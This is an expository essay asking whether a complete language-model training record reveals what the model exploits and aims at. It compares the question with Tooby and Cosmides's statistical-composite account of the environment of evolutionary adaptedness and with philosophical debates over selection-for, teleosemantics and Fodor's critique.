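# Ancestral environments as statistical composites and the effective training distribution

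## The argument from complete training records

Evolutionary psychologists study the human mind as a product of natural selection. They explain a trait such as sexual jealousy or incest avoidance by the problem it solved for human ancestors, so they need an account of the conditions in which those ancestors lived. These conditions are usually called the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA). *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defines the EEA as a statistical composite of past circumstances rather than a place or a period. No one recorded those circumstances at the time, and most of the evidence for them is indirect.

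Machine learning appears to offer a better-documented case than human evolution. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also gets its dispositions from its history. Its developers run it through trillions of words, adjusting it as they go, and they can keep a full record of what they did. But that record may show which documents the model saw without showing which patterns in them it came to use. Even someone with the full record might therefore have to guess at what the model relies on and what it is trying to achieve, as with the human past.

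### Selection and adaptation

Organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, and designs vary. When a difference in design affects how often organisms reproduce, the more successful version becomes more common in the next generation and usually keeps spreading until the whole population has it. Tooby and Cosmides describe this as a feedback process, because a design's properties affect how many copies of it there will be. The process has no foresight, and an animal receives its genes at conception, so only its ancestors' surroundings can explain why it has its design.

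An adaptation is a trait that develops reliably in each generation and whose genetic basis spread because the trait solved a recurring problem better than the alternatives then present in the population. Many other traits result from chance or are by-products, which come along with an adaptation but contribute nothing themselves, such as the whiteness of bone. Biologists identify adaptations by looking for signs of special design, such as economy, precision and reliability. The trait must fit the problem too closely for chance to be a probable explanation.

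Psychological mechanisms are harder to inspect than bones, so the theory of selection guides the search for them. Tooby and Cosmides had set out this method a year earlier in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*. Natural selection defines the information-processing problems that an organism had to solve, and cognitive psychologists can then look for the procedures that solve them.

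Their worked example in the 1990 paper is incest avoidance. Inbreeding brings harmful recessive genes together and raises the burden of disease, so general theory predicts selection against it. The researcher then asks how severe this harm was among ancestral foraging peoples, how often close relatives had the opportunity to mate, and which cues distinguished relatives from strangers. Children who grew up side by side were usually kin, so early association was a dependable cue. That points to the kind of mechanism proposed by the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, in which living closely together in the first years of life dampens later sexual interest. The Israeli kibbutzim provided something close to an experiment, because they separated shared upbringing from kinship, which ordinarily went together in the ancestral past. Unrelated children raised together there in small groups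 from infancy grew up without sexual interest in one another, as expected if the mechanism responds to early association.

Paul Turke, a critic of this approach, objected that the past cannot be observed and that we know too little about it. Tooby and Cosmides replied that much of the past environment persists (light, chemistry and parasites are much as they were) and that adaptations are also a kind of record, since eyes are evidence that there was light and immune systems that there was disease. They conceded that using adaptations to discover the past and the past to discover adaptations sounds circular, but argued that with hundreds or thousands of adaptations per species, the reliable inferences come to outnumber the unknowns. Whether or not that answer succeeds, it shows that much of the work is reasoning backwards from the organism to its environment. A full record of the environment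 would make that reasoning unnecessary.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers feed the model passages from an enormous collection of text and compare its probabilities with the token that follows. The model's error on a single token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred.

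The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss averaged over a batch of examples and η for the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Commonly used optimisers refine this rule but follow the same principle. Training normally updates the parameters even when the model's best guess is correct, because the loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of the right token. The program handles tokens and probabilities, with no explicit rules for grammar, facts or tone. Any statistical relation in the text that helps with prediction can shape the parameters.

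Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material. Some fine-tuning applies the same loss to example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum or runs code, or from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

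Training therefore resembles selection in that past consequences shape later dispositions. The mechanisms are quite different, because gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters in a direction it calculates, while natural selection acts on a population of variants that reproduce at different rates.

### What a training log holds

A training log, in the broad sense, is everything needed to describe what happened in a training run. It includes the data and their order, the proportion of each data source, the code, the settings, the random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random choices) and the rewards. It also includes any checkpoints the developers kept, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training.

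Few models come with anything close to a complete training record. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and its university partners, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as the entire "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into the models. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. It then went through "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by training on 100 billion tokens to teach it to handle long documents. Finally, it was fine-tuned on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning. The institute published the data for each stage, the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the training logs.

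Two details of that release show what a complete training record has to contain. The pool of cleaned pretraining text held 9 trillion tokens, but the mix prepared for training held about 6 trillion, some of them repeats, so readers could not learn from a list of sources what the model had seen or how often. Ettinger and colleagues also report restarts after crashes, two parallel midtraining runs whose results they merged, and repeated fine-tuning runs with different settings. The record has to include these as well, or it would not accurately describe how the model was trained.

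A newer example is Apertus 1.5, an openly documented Swiss model that works with images as well as text. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers released the data, code and checkpoints that outsiders need to retrace every stage of the model's development.

Outsiders usually have far less than a complete training record. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 14 releases they classed as open-source or reproducible met 16 criteria on average. The other 27, whose developers had published the parameters but little of what was used to produce them, met about five. None of those 27 provided the training code, enough information to replicate the data, or an adequate breakdown of the subjects the text covered. Disclosure does not reliably improve with time, either. Across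 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, scores fell in 11 and rose in six. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, but the reports on its successors gave no equivalent list. The audit covered only models that anyone can download, and the public record is generally thinner still for commercial systems that customers reach through a website. The audit measured only what developers published, so a developer with a low score may still hold a complete log privately.

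### The argument

The argument from complete training records has three premises:

1. The ancestral environment of human beings is largely unknown, whereas developers record a model's training environment in full.
2. The environment in which a learner learned fixes what it comes to exploit.
3. Whatever the record fixes, a reader can read from the record.

Therefore a reader of the training log can tell what the model exploits, and so what it aims at.

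A model exploits a regularity when changing that regularity, with the others held fixed, changes the model's output. This definition covers shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere, as well as the rules the designers hoped the model would learn.

No author appears to defend the whole argument, which combines claims that different writers make separately. *The Standard Analogy* comes closest. It is a fictional dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about making AI systems safe, and Doomimir, who is not. Simplicia argues that evolution gave very sparse feedback, based only on which genes spread, while developers can specify billions of inputs and outputs and so "micromanage the finest details" of a model's EEA. She adds that aliens who watched humans in their ancestral environment could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar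 and fun rather than gene frequencies. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this, but he expects the same aliens to foresee that language models will care about things humans have no words for. Both characters therefore think that an able enough observer could infer a learner's motives from its training history, but they disagree about what the observer would find. Simplicia does not quite hold the second premise, though, because she also relies on a fact about the learner, that neural networks favour simple functions.

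*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a post by an engineer then at OpenAI, states that premise more bluntly. After training many generative models, he noticed that different designs produced much the same output when given enough parameters and enough time on the same data. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". The post reports a practitioner's impression, without measurements, and models that produce similar output on familiar material may still rely on different regularities.

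Some philosophers reach a related position from theories of biological function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection and holds that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares training to natural selection because both determine which dispositions persist. It counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. On both views, the training history determines what a disposition is for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats it as an open question whether training is the relevant kind of selection, and argues that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, have the history that such functions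 require. All these claims are about what gives a disposition its function, and someone could accept them while doubting that anyone can discover the function by examining the training data.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state that doubt explicitly in their position paper *You Are What You Eat*. They agree that the structure of the data shapes a model's internal structure, which in turn shapes its behaviour in new situations. But they argue that this influence is indirect, and that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. They call for a science of the steps between data and behaviour, which would be unnecessary if the third premise already held.

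### Recorded, determined, recoverable

The argument slides between three questions, and an answer to one of them need not carry over to the others.

How complete a training record is depends on whether the developers saved the order of the examples as well as the examples, and the rewards as well as the prompts. Employees and members of the public also have access to different files.

The question of what the record determines is causal, and the answer depends on what "the record" includes. If it includes only the text, the claim is the engineer's view that the same data will give the same behaviour whatever the learner. If it also includes the code, the starting parameters, the order of the data and the random seeds, the claim is only that a faithful rerun would yield the same model. This second claim is much weaker, and someone might accept it and still think that the text alone leaves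 a great deal open.

The question of what a reader can recover is about knowledge. The product of two very large prime numbers determines both of them, but nobody has published a practical method for finding them from the product with an ordinary computer. A reader can also recover facts that no one recorded, as when a biologist infers from the existence of eyes that ancestral animals lived in light.

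The last words of the conclusion, "and so what it aims at", are a further inference. In the kibbutz, the mechanism responded to a shared childhood, but on Tooby and Cosmides's account its purpose was to avoid inbreeding. Someone who knew only which cue the mechanism used would still have to find out its purpose.

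## The ancestral environment as a statistical composite

The argument from complete training records relies on the fact that developers record a model's training, whereas nobody recorded the human past. Whether a full enough account of that past would give researchers the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) depends on what the term means, and psychologists have not always used it in the same way.

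The British psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the phrase in the late 1960s, in his work on attachment, the bond between infants and the adults who look after them. Babies cry when left alone and cling to a familiar adult. Bowlby argued that this behaviour evolved because it kept infants near someone who could protect them from predators. He also argued that people today almost certainly don't live in any of the environments where it evolved.

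Later writers often treated those older conditions as a period and a way of life. Evolutionary psychologists took the term EEA from Bowlby, as Laland (2002) recounts in *Sense and Nonsense*, and generally understood it as the world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene, about 2.6 million to about 12,000 years ago. If the EEA were that world, a complete history of the Pleistocene would describe it.

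### The 1990 definition

Tooby and Cosmides reject this reading. They define the EEA as a statistical composite of the properties of ancestral environments that were relevant to an adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors encountered them and by their consequences for fitness. The EEA, they write, "is not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". Fitness here means roughly the average number of offspring left by animals with a given design, so it is a property of the design rather than of an individual.

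An environment has far more properties than any adaptation responds to. A woodland has a temperature range, a mix of parasites, a smell after rain and a particular number of pebbles. The composite includes only the properties that interacted with the organism's existing design. The colour of ripe fruit, for example, cannot favour a preference for red in an animal that cannot tell red from green.

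In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) points out that two primate species may evolve side by side in the same trees, yet each has its own EEA to the extent that it is adapted to different features of those trees, or to the same features in different ways. Even a detailed description of the trees would apply equally to both species, so it could not distinguish their EEAs.

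The EEA also differs between adaptations within a species. Tooby and Cosmides tie it to the period in which a design feature changed from one state to another, together with any later period in which selection maintained it. For the human language faculty, that period runs from the faculty's first appearance until it reached its present structure, and a proper analysis might have to divide the period into stages. The eye is far older and evolved under different conditions.

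They do allow a shorthand for most purposes, in which the EEA of a species means the weighted composite for the most recent stretch of its evolution, when its present adaptations took their modern form. They had used "Pleistocene" in this sense for humans. One minor exception they name is the ability of many adults in herding peoples to digest milk, which spread after the Pleistocene ended.

### Weighting by frequency and by consequence

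The two weights can pull apart, and a small invented example shows how far. Suppose that a lineage spends 90% of its generations in a wet habitat, A, and 10% in a dry one, B. A new design of kidney saves water. Let the "stake" be the reproductive advantage of the new kidney over the old one, which is small in A, where water rarely runs short, and twenty times larger in B. The contribution of each habitat is its frequency multiplied by its stake, and its share of the composite is that contribution divided by the total:

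wᵢ = fᵢsᵢ / Σⱼfⱼsⱼ

| Habitat | Share of generations | Stake | Contribution | Share of composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wet) | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 31% |
| B (dry) | 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 69% |

At a random moment, this lineage would probably be in the wet habitat, but the dry habitat accounted for more than two thirds of the selection that shaped the kidney. The dry habitat outweighs the wet one whenever its stake is more than nine times as large.

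To see what these units do, let one unit be an advantage of a tenth of one per cent per generation. Over a thousand generations, the 900 spent in A multiply the ratio of new kidneys to old ones by about 2.5, and the 100 spent in B multiply it by about 7.2. Together they multiply it by about 18. (Strictly, such advantages multiply from one generation to the next, so adding up the stakes is an approximation, but it is a close one when the advantages are small.)

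Suppose that the new kidney also lowers reproduction slightly, by one unit, in the wet habitat. The total is then 2.0 minus 0.9, or 1.1, so the new design still spreads, and its ratio to the old one roughly triples over the thousand generations. It becomes standard even though it lowers reproduction in nine generations out of ten. The order of events could change this result, though, because 900 wet generations in a row might eliminate the new kidney before the first drought.

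The composite for the kidney therefore need not resemble the lineage's typical environment, or any environment that ever existed. A different adaptation in the same animals would have different weights. For a defence against a parasite that lives in standing water, for example, nearly all of the composite might come from habitat A.

Tooby and Cosmides use the frequency part of the weighting to answer Paul Turke, the critic who had objected that too little is known about the past. Turke asked why the last 500 human generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides reply that they don't, but that the proper comparison is with the last 50,000, which are a hundred times as important. That figure counts generations and leaves out the stakes. Under the 1990 definition, a short period with very high stakes could outweigh a long one, as seems to be the case for milk digestion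 in herding peoples. Their argument about complexity is better. An adaptation that depends on a single gene needs only enough time for that gene to spread, but a complex one needs many genes to become established, and 500 generations allow little time for that.

### Invariances

Tooby and Cosmides describe a composite by breaking it down into "invariances", statistical regularities that affected fitness and lasted long enough to change the design of an adaptation. The word is slightly misleading, because the conditions themselves may vary a great deal. Only the description that captures their average effect on the design has to stay constant.

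Their examples range from simple to elaborate. One invariance might be that the temperature was always above freezing. Another might be that it had a mean of 31.2 °C and a standard deviation of 8.1, in which case the amount of variation is part of what the organism is adapted to. The most elaborate example is a made-up case in which shrikes prey on kangaroo rats, which are small desert rodents. In it, predation is 17.6% more likely under a cloudless full moon than at new moon, during the first 60 days after the winter solstice, for animals that range as adult males do.

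The last condition concerns what the kangaroo rat is doing. A naturalist who mapped the desert, counted the shrikes and logged the phases of the moon would miss this regularity unless they also sorted the attacks by what the victims were doing. Tooby and Cosmides therefore say that an invariance is calculated from the point of view of a particular design at a particular time. A researcher has to decide whose adaptation is in question before listing the invariances in an environment.

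The organism need not represent the invariance in any such form. A kangaroo rat that stayed under cover on bright winter nights would benefit from the regularity without tracking percentages. The conditional belongs in the researcher's account of the problem, and only to the extent that the adaptation reflects it.

### Childhood association and kinship

The Westermarck mechanism shows how an invariance can link a cue with the thing it stands for. No animal can inspect another's genes, so selection could only build a mechanism that responds to something observable that correlated with relatedness in the past. Symons makes the same point about age. Men cannot perceive a woman's age directly, so selection could only have shaped them to respond to visible features that correlated with it. Where contraception is common, those features last longer than they used to.

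The observable cue for incest avoidance is early association, which usually went with kinship among ancestral foragers. The cue did not need to be perfect. In an invented example, 100 pairs of children grow up together and would become mates as adults without an avoidance mechanism. Sixty pairs are siblings and forty are not. If each sibling match would reduce fitness by ten units, and each lost match between unrelated partners reduces it by one, avoidance prevents a loss of 600 units and causes a loss of 40. A mechanism that is wrong in two cases out of five would still spread easily. The weighting therefore applies to cues as well as to habitats, and a rule can be right for the composite even if it regularly misfires in ordinary life.

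In the kibbutz nurseries, the rule misfired for nearly everyone it affected. Tooby and Cosmides call the raising of unrelated children together an "environmental mutation". In their view, organisms inherit both their genes and the lasting features of the environment that their development relies on, and a change in either can disrupt an adaptation. The kibbutz children had the usual genes, but their environment lacked the usual connection between sharing a nursery and sharing parents.

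This account separates the EEA from the environment in which an individual grows up. The ancestral composite explains why people have a rule that turns early association into sexual disinterest, and the kibbutz explains which individuals the rule applied to. On this view, it does not matter whether the children gained anything by avoiding one another. Tooby and Cosmides contrast their approach with one that explains behaviour by its present benefits, which would lead researchers to look for an advantage in marrying outside the nursery. They mockingly suggest that relative strangers might be easier to deceive.

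Other evidence comes from families in Taiwan that adopted a girl in early childhood and later married her to one of their sons. Arthur Wolf and Chieh-shan Huang found that couples who had grown up together were often averse to the marriage. Custom encouraged these marriages, so a simple ban on marrying within the household cannot explain the couples' reluctance.

Later studies have revised the account of the cue. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, cite a 2007 study they carried out with Debra Lieberman, which found two cues in siblings. One was how long they had lived together as children. The other, available only to older siblings, was having seen their mother care for the younger one as a baby. When people had this second cue, how long they had lived together made little difference. Younger siblings cannot have seen an older one's infancy,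 so they have to rely on living together, as the kibbutz children did.

Evidence from the kibbutzim is more mixed than the standard account suggests. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed sixty people raised in the communal system, and many recalled being attracted to members of their group. The low rate of marriage within these groups may therefore reflect their closeness and expectations as well as an evolved aversion. Memories of adolescence are weak evidence about a mechanism that may only reduce attraction, but they do count against the claim that attraction was absent.

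Cases in which an old regularity no longer holds are now called evolutionary mismatch. The composite limits what a claim of mismatch can mean. Symons argues that calling an environment novel for a species means that at least one feature to which the species is adapted lies outside that feature's historical range. Gravity and conditions in the womb have changed little, and most adaptations still encounter the conditions they need. Cofnas (2016) writes that mismatch involves a departure from the ancestral environment in some "essential-but-not-yet-defined" way, and philosophers were still trying to clarify the idea when Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*. Some of this difficulty comes from the EEA itself, because identifying the essential departures requires knowing what the adaptation relied on.

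### Objections

A statistical composite of ancestral environments can include any amount of variation, just as a single frequency table can contain widely scattered entries. This answers Turke's objection, as reported by Tooby and Cosmides, that talk of an EEA turns the past into a "featureless monolith". He argued that it implies human ancestors lived in one constant setting until farming began, when in fact they occupied many habitats.

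Some adaptations are responses to variation. Tooby and Cosmides describe a cleaner fish, *Labroides dimidiata*, in which an individual usually starts life as a female and turns male when it becomes the largest in its group. The species-wide adaptation is the rule for when to change sex, and that rule would be pointless if group sizes and ranks never varied. So Turke's charge fails against the definition. It has more force against the shorthand, although Tooby and Cosmides write that they were surprised to be described as believing in a simple and constant Pleistocene.

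In *The adaptive legacy of human evolution*, the biological anthropologist Robert Foley (1995) searched for the EEA and examined how far people today are suited to a particular ancestral setting. In *An Evolutionary and Chronological Framework for Human Social Behaviour*, he traces human social evolution through eight key events and argues that the order and dating of such events bear on how old each behaviour is and why it evolved. If social traits arose at different times under different pressures, a single human EEA looks like an artificial average.

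Tooby and Cosmides can accept most of this, since their definition already gives each adaptation its own EEA. But researchers who follow that definition have to establish when each adaptation took shape and which conditions mattered then, instead of relying on one picture of hunter-gatherer life for every trait.

The anthropologist William Irons proposed replacing the EEA with the "adaptively relevant environment", the features of the environment that an adaptation must interact with to confer its advantage. This comes close to the 1990 definition without the history. Irons's concept is practical because a researcher can check whether those features are still present without deciding how people lived half a million years ago. In the kibbutz, for instance, the missing feature is the link between early association and kinship. But the concept omits the weighting of past conditions. A list of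 the features an adaptation needs does not explain why selection favored that design when another would have done better in most generations. The water-saving kidney, which works slightly worse in wet conditions, makes sense only when rare droughts are given their full weight.

It is also hard to decide how finely to describe the conditions. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* identifies this difficulty, which philosophers call the grain problem, as one of three obstacles to specifying what a mental mechanism is for. Choosing a mate, for example, might be one adaptive problem or several, such as judging health, judging reliability and avoiding relatives. The proposed solutions seem to require detailed information about the EEA, but a researcher needs some view of the problem before deciding which details to collect. Tooby and Cosmides would answer that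 the right grain is whatever the adaptation reflects, as they say of invariances. That standard is reasonable once someone has described the adaptation, but it is less helpful to a researcher who hopes to use the environment to discover one.

Tooby and Cosmides answer the charge of circularity by arguing that reliable inferences come to outnumber the unknowns. They compare this to Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. For example, several adaptations bear on ancestral mating. Male sexual jealousy suggests that female infidelity occurred, and physiological adaptations to competition between the sperm of different males bear on the same question. Women's preferences suggest that men's resources mattered.

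The comparison is only partly apt, because simultaneous equations have a unique solution only when enough of them are independent. Three inferences about mating are not independent if each relies on the assumptions that the trait is an adaptation and that foragers lived in a certain way. Since every adaptation has its own EEA, each new one also adds unknowns. The method should therefore work best for conditions that many adaptations share, such as light or disease, and less well for social arrangements that only a few traits provide evidence about.

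### Later restatements

By 1992, Tooby and Cosmides were defining the ancestral environment as the enduring properties of the environment in which an organism evolved, and stressing that an adaptation fits those properties as a key fits a lock. They argued that conditions lasting only a few generations have little lasting effect, because the selection they cause disappears or reverses when the conditions end. They also counted the rest of the body as part of the environment of any one design feature, since it too is a lasting set of conditions. A tendon's environment, for example, includes muscle and bone.

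Tooby and Cosmides (2005) later gave a more formal version in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*. They describe the EEA of an adaptation as the composite of the enduring selection pressures, or cause-and-effect relationships, that made the underlying alleles (alternative versions of a gene) more common. The process ends when the alleles become typical of the species or reach a stable balance with competing alleles.

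The 1990 wording defines the composite as a weighted set of properties. The later wording defines it as a set of causal relationships and drops the explicit weights, although they remain implicit in the idea of a push, since a pressure that acts often or strongly raises an allele's frequency more. The change makes it harder to mistake the EEA for a description of physical surroundings. It also makes the EEA harder to observe, since researchers have to infer the causal relationship between a condition and the spread of an allele.

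The 2005 chapter also illustrates how much the EEAs of two human adaptations can differ. The natural light to which vertebrate eyes are adapted has stayed fairly constant for hundreds of millions of years, and anyone can still observe it by turning off artificial lights. The chapter estimates that the social and foraging conditions that led men to provide for their children are almost certainly less than two million years old.

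The 2015 restatement repeats the 2005 definition almost word for word, but the sentence introducing it describes a different habitat. In 2005 Tooby and Cosmides wrote that the human line probably began on the edges of the African savannahs, and in 2015 they placed its origin in open woodland. They did not need to change the definition when they changed their account of the habitat.

### A complete diary of the Pleistocene

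If we had a complete record of every storm, meal, illness, birth and death among human ancestors in the Pleistocene, Turke's complaint that the past is unobservable would no longer apply. We could also get one of the two weights almost directly, by counting how often each condition occurred.

The diary would not yet be the EEA. A single diary of the trees would cover both of Symons's primates, but each species has its own composite. A reader would also need to know which features of the trees each animal's design responded to, which the entries would not record.

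The second weight is harder to extract than the first. The diary would list births and deaths, but the stake of a condition is the difference one design makes compared with its rivals. Symons insists that differences in the number of offspring count as natural selection only when differences in design cause them. His example is fever. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest young, because they were the sickest to begin with. Someone who tallied the diary without knowing what fever does might conclude that it was a defect.

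If the diary also listed everyone's genes, a reader could compare people who carried a given allele with similar people who did not. But Symons adds that effects too small to detect can matter greatly over evolutionary time. For example, the water-saving kidney had an advantage of a tenth of one per cent in the wet habitat. If the standard deviation in number of offspring is about equal to the mean, a reader would need records of some eight million people with that kidney, and as many without it, for the difference to equal two standard errors.

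Tooby and Cosmides call species "data recording instruments" whose designs have registered, weighted and summed an enormous number of encounters with the past. But different histories can produce the same sum. A kidney that spread through rare droughts would have spread just as far under mild water shortages in every generation, and its structure alone might not show which had happened. A researcher would learn much more from the animal and a diary of ancestral conditions together than from either alone. If two conditions always occurred together, though, the researcher still could not tell which one the design was selected for.

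## Which property was selected for when several occur together

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If every ancestor that did one also did the other, a record of which animals thrived would fit both properties equally well. Yet biologists say that hearts evolved because they pump blood. The American philosopher Elliott Sober gave the standard account of what they mean in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy as an illustration.

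The toy is a closed cylinder divided by discs, with smaller holes in each disc than in the one above. It contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When a child shakes it, the green balls end up at the bottom. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection of green balls, because they succeed, but selection for smallness, because their size gets them through the holes.

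Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says there is selection *for* a trait in a population if and only if having that trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully there. Selection *of* a trait requires only that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it (Sober, 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*).

In the toy, "green" and "small" apply to exactly the same balls, so philosophers call the two properties coextensive. Anything true about the average success of the green balls is also true of the small ones. But a true statement about selection for smallness becomes false when "greenness" replaces "smallness". *Fodor Against Darwinism* uses the term "intensional" for contexts where such a substitution can fail.

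Biologists have long known that a useless trait can spread along with a useful one. A single gene may have two effects, or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. When Russian researchers bred foxes for tameness, they also got foxes with floppy ears and curly tails. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, reviewing a later book on the subject in The New York Review of Books, adds that a trait may be a side effect of some other developmental or biochemical property that varied and was heritable.

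### Three kinds of environment

Features of an organism's environment also occur together. In *Adaptation and Environment*, Brandon (1990) describes natural selection as differences in reproduction that result from differences in adaptedness to a common selective environment. The selective environment consists of the features that affect how well competing types do relative to one another. Brandon distinguishes it from two broader notions. The external environment is everything outside the population, living or not, and the ecological environment consists of the external features that affect how well the organisms survive and reproduce.

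A hypothetical field of grass shows how the three differ. Some of the plants have a tolerance for zinc in the soil that the others lack, and it slightly reduces the number of seeds they produce.

| Patch | Seeds per ordinary plant | Seeds per tolerant plant | Ratio, tolerant to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soil | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Plain soil with pink gravel | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Fertilised soil | 200 | 180 | 0.9 |
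| Zinc-rich soil | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |

The field has four external environments but only three ecological ones, because the gravel makes no difference to any plant. It has two selective environments, because only zinc changes which type does better. Fertiliser doubles the seeds of both types, so their ratio stays the same.

Lewontin defines an organism's environment as the external conditions with which it has "effective interactions". *Three Kinds of Niche Construction* quotes this definition, which is closest to the ecological notion of environment.

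Tooby and Cosmides's statistical composite is most like the selective environment, because its stakes also measure one design's advantage over another. A condition that helps both designs equally, as fertiliser does here, has a stake of zero.

The resemblance is incomplete because the composite adds up conditions over a whole evolutionary history. In *Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection*, Jeler examines Brandon's thesis that claims about selection hold only relative to a homogeneous environment. On that thesis, selection for the water-saving kidney in wet and dry habitats would count as two separate cases. The philosopher Roberta Millstein prefers to speak of selection in a single population, even when its environment varies, though Jeler does not find the arguments for this decisive. The composite pools habitats, as Millstein does, but also pools generations.

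Measuring a selective environment by relative success also does not identify the cause of that success. Suppose the zinc-rich patch is also the driest, and the tolerant plants also have deeper roots. The ratio of 3.0 shows that something about the patch favours these plants, but it could be the zinc or the dryness.

### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past it. In a pond this is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a pellet moved by an experimenter. Certain cells in the frog's visual system fire in both cases. They might be detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things, which mostly occurred together in the frog's ancestral surroundings.

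The case matters to philosophers who try to explain how a state of the brain can be about something. Teleological theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on biological functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Supporters usually take a thing's function to be whatever it was selected for, so if several answers fit the history of selection, the frog's signal has no definite content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem, in which a theory allows many contents where science and common sense support only one. The choice of content also determines whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet. It is mistaken if the signal means "food", but correct, though unlucky, if the signal means "small dark moving thing".

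The philosopher Ruth Millikan starts with the systems that use the signal, such as the tongue and the gut. She asks what had to be true for those systems to do their jobs on the occasions when snapping helped ancestral frogs. The prey had to be food, because its darkness provided no nourishment. On her account, the signal therefore means something like "frog food". The relevant evidence is how snapping contributed to survival, including what happened after the frog swallowed.

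*How Frogs See the World* proposes testing theories of content by whether their answers fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. Millikan's theory fails this test for the frog, because it leaves smallness, darkness and movement out of the content, and biologists need those properties to explain why the frog snapped at a pellet.

Karen Neander holds that a state carries information about whatever causes it, and that it represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect the light that reaches a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not, so the frog's detector represents small, dark, moving things. Neander would also count evidence from experiments on the nervous system. In her most detailed case, the toad, some brain cells respond to anything with the right worm-like shape and motion, whether or not it is prey.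 An experimenter can vary the stimulus and record which changes alter the cells' firing.

A frog with damaged vision might snap at a pale, motionless snail and get a meal. Its signal would be correct on Millikan's account, because there was food, but false on Neander's, because nothing small and dark had moved. Millikan and Neander could still agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors, which fed themselves by catching flies and caught flies by responding to small dark moving things. All these properties helped produce the same success, so the dispute is largely about which of them gives a signal its meaning.

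The American philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a more pessimistic conclusion. *Against Fodor* reports his argument that selection alone cannot distinguish between dispositions to respond to properties that always occur together. An ancestral frog that snapped at small dark things ate exactly as many flies as one that snapped at flies, as long as all the small dark things were flies and all the flies were small and dark. Fodor's own theory of content relies on what the frog would do if the properties were separated. It would still snap at dark specks in a pond without flies, but not at flies that did not look like dark specks. An experimenter can find this out from a living frog without knowing anything about its ancestors.

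### The argument against selection for

Fodor later extended this doubt from frogs to the whole theory of natural selection. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007), an essay in the London Review of Books, he asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. He compared the bears to a cathedral with a dome supported by arches. Such arches always have spandrels, roughly triangular spaces, between them. Fodor thinks the arches are there to hold up the dome, and the spandrels are a by-product, only because the architect had the dome in mind, whereas polar bears had no architect.

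The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini joined him in a book-length version of the argument, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, 2010). Both accept that species evolved from common ancestors, and their target is natural selection as the explanation of how. Sober sets out their main argument for two coextensive traits, T and T*, roughly as follows:

1. If there was selection for T but not for T*, then certain counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened in other circumstances) are true. For example, if T and T* had been separate, T would have spread and T* would not.
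2. Such counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

Therefore, it is false that there was selection for T but not for T*.

The first premise distinguishes the heart's pumping from the noise it makes. A heart that pumped silently would still have spread, whereas one that made noise without pumping would have killed its owner. The second premise comes from the comparison with breeding. A breeder's intentions could decide whether a fox was chosen for tameness or for floppy ears, but without a breeder, only a law could decide this. Nobody in the dispute rejects the third premise.

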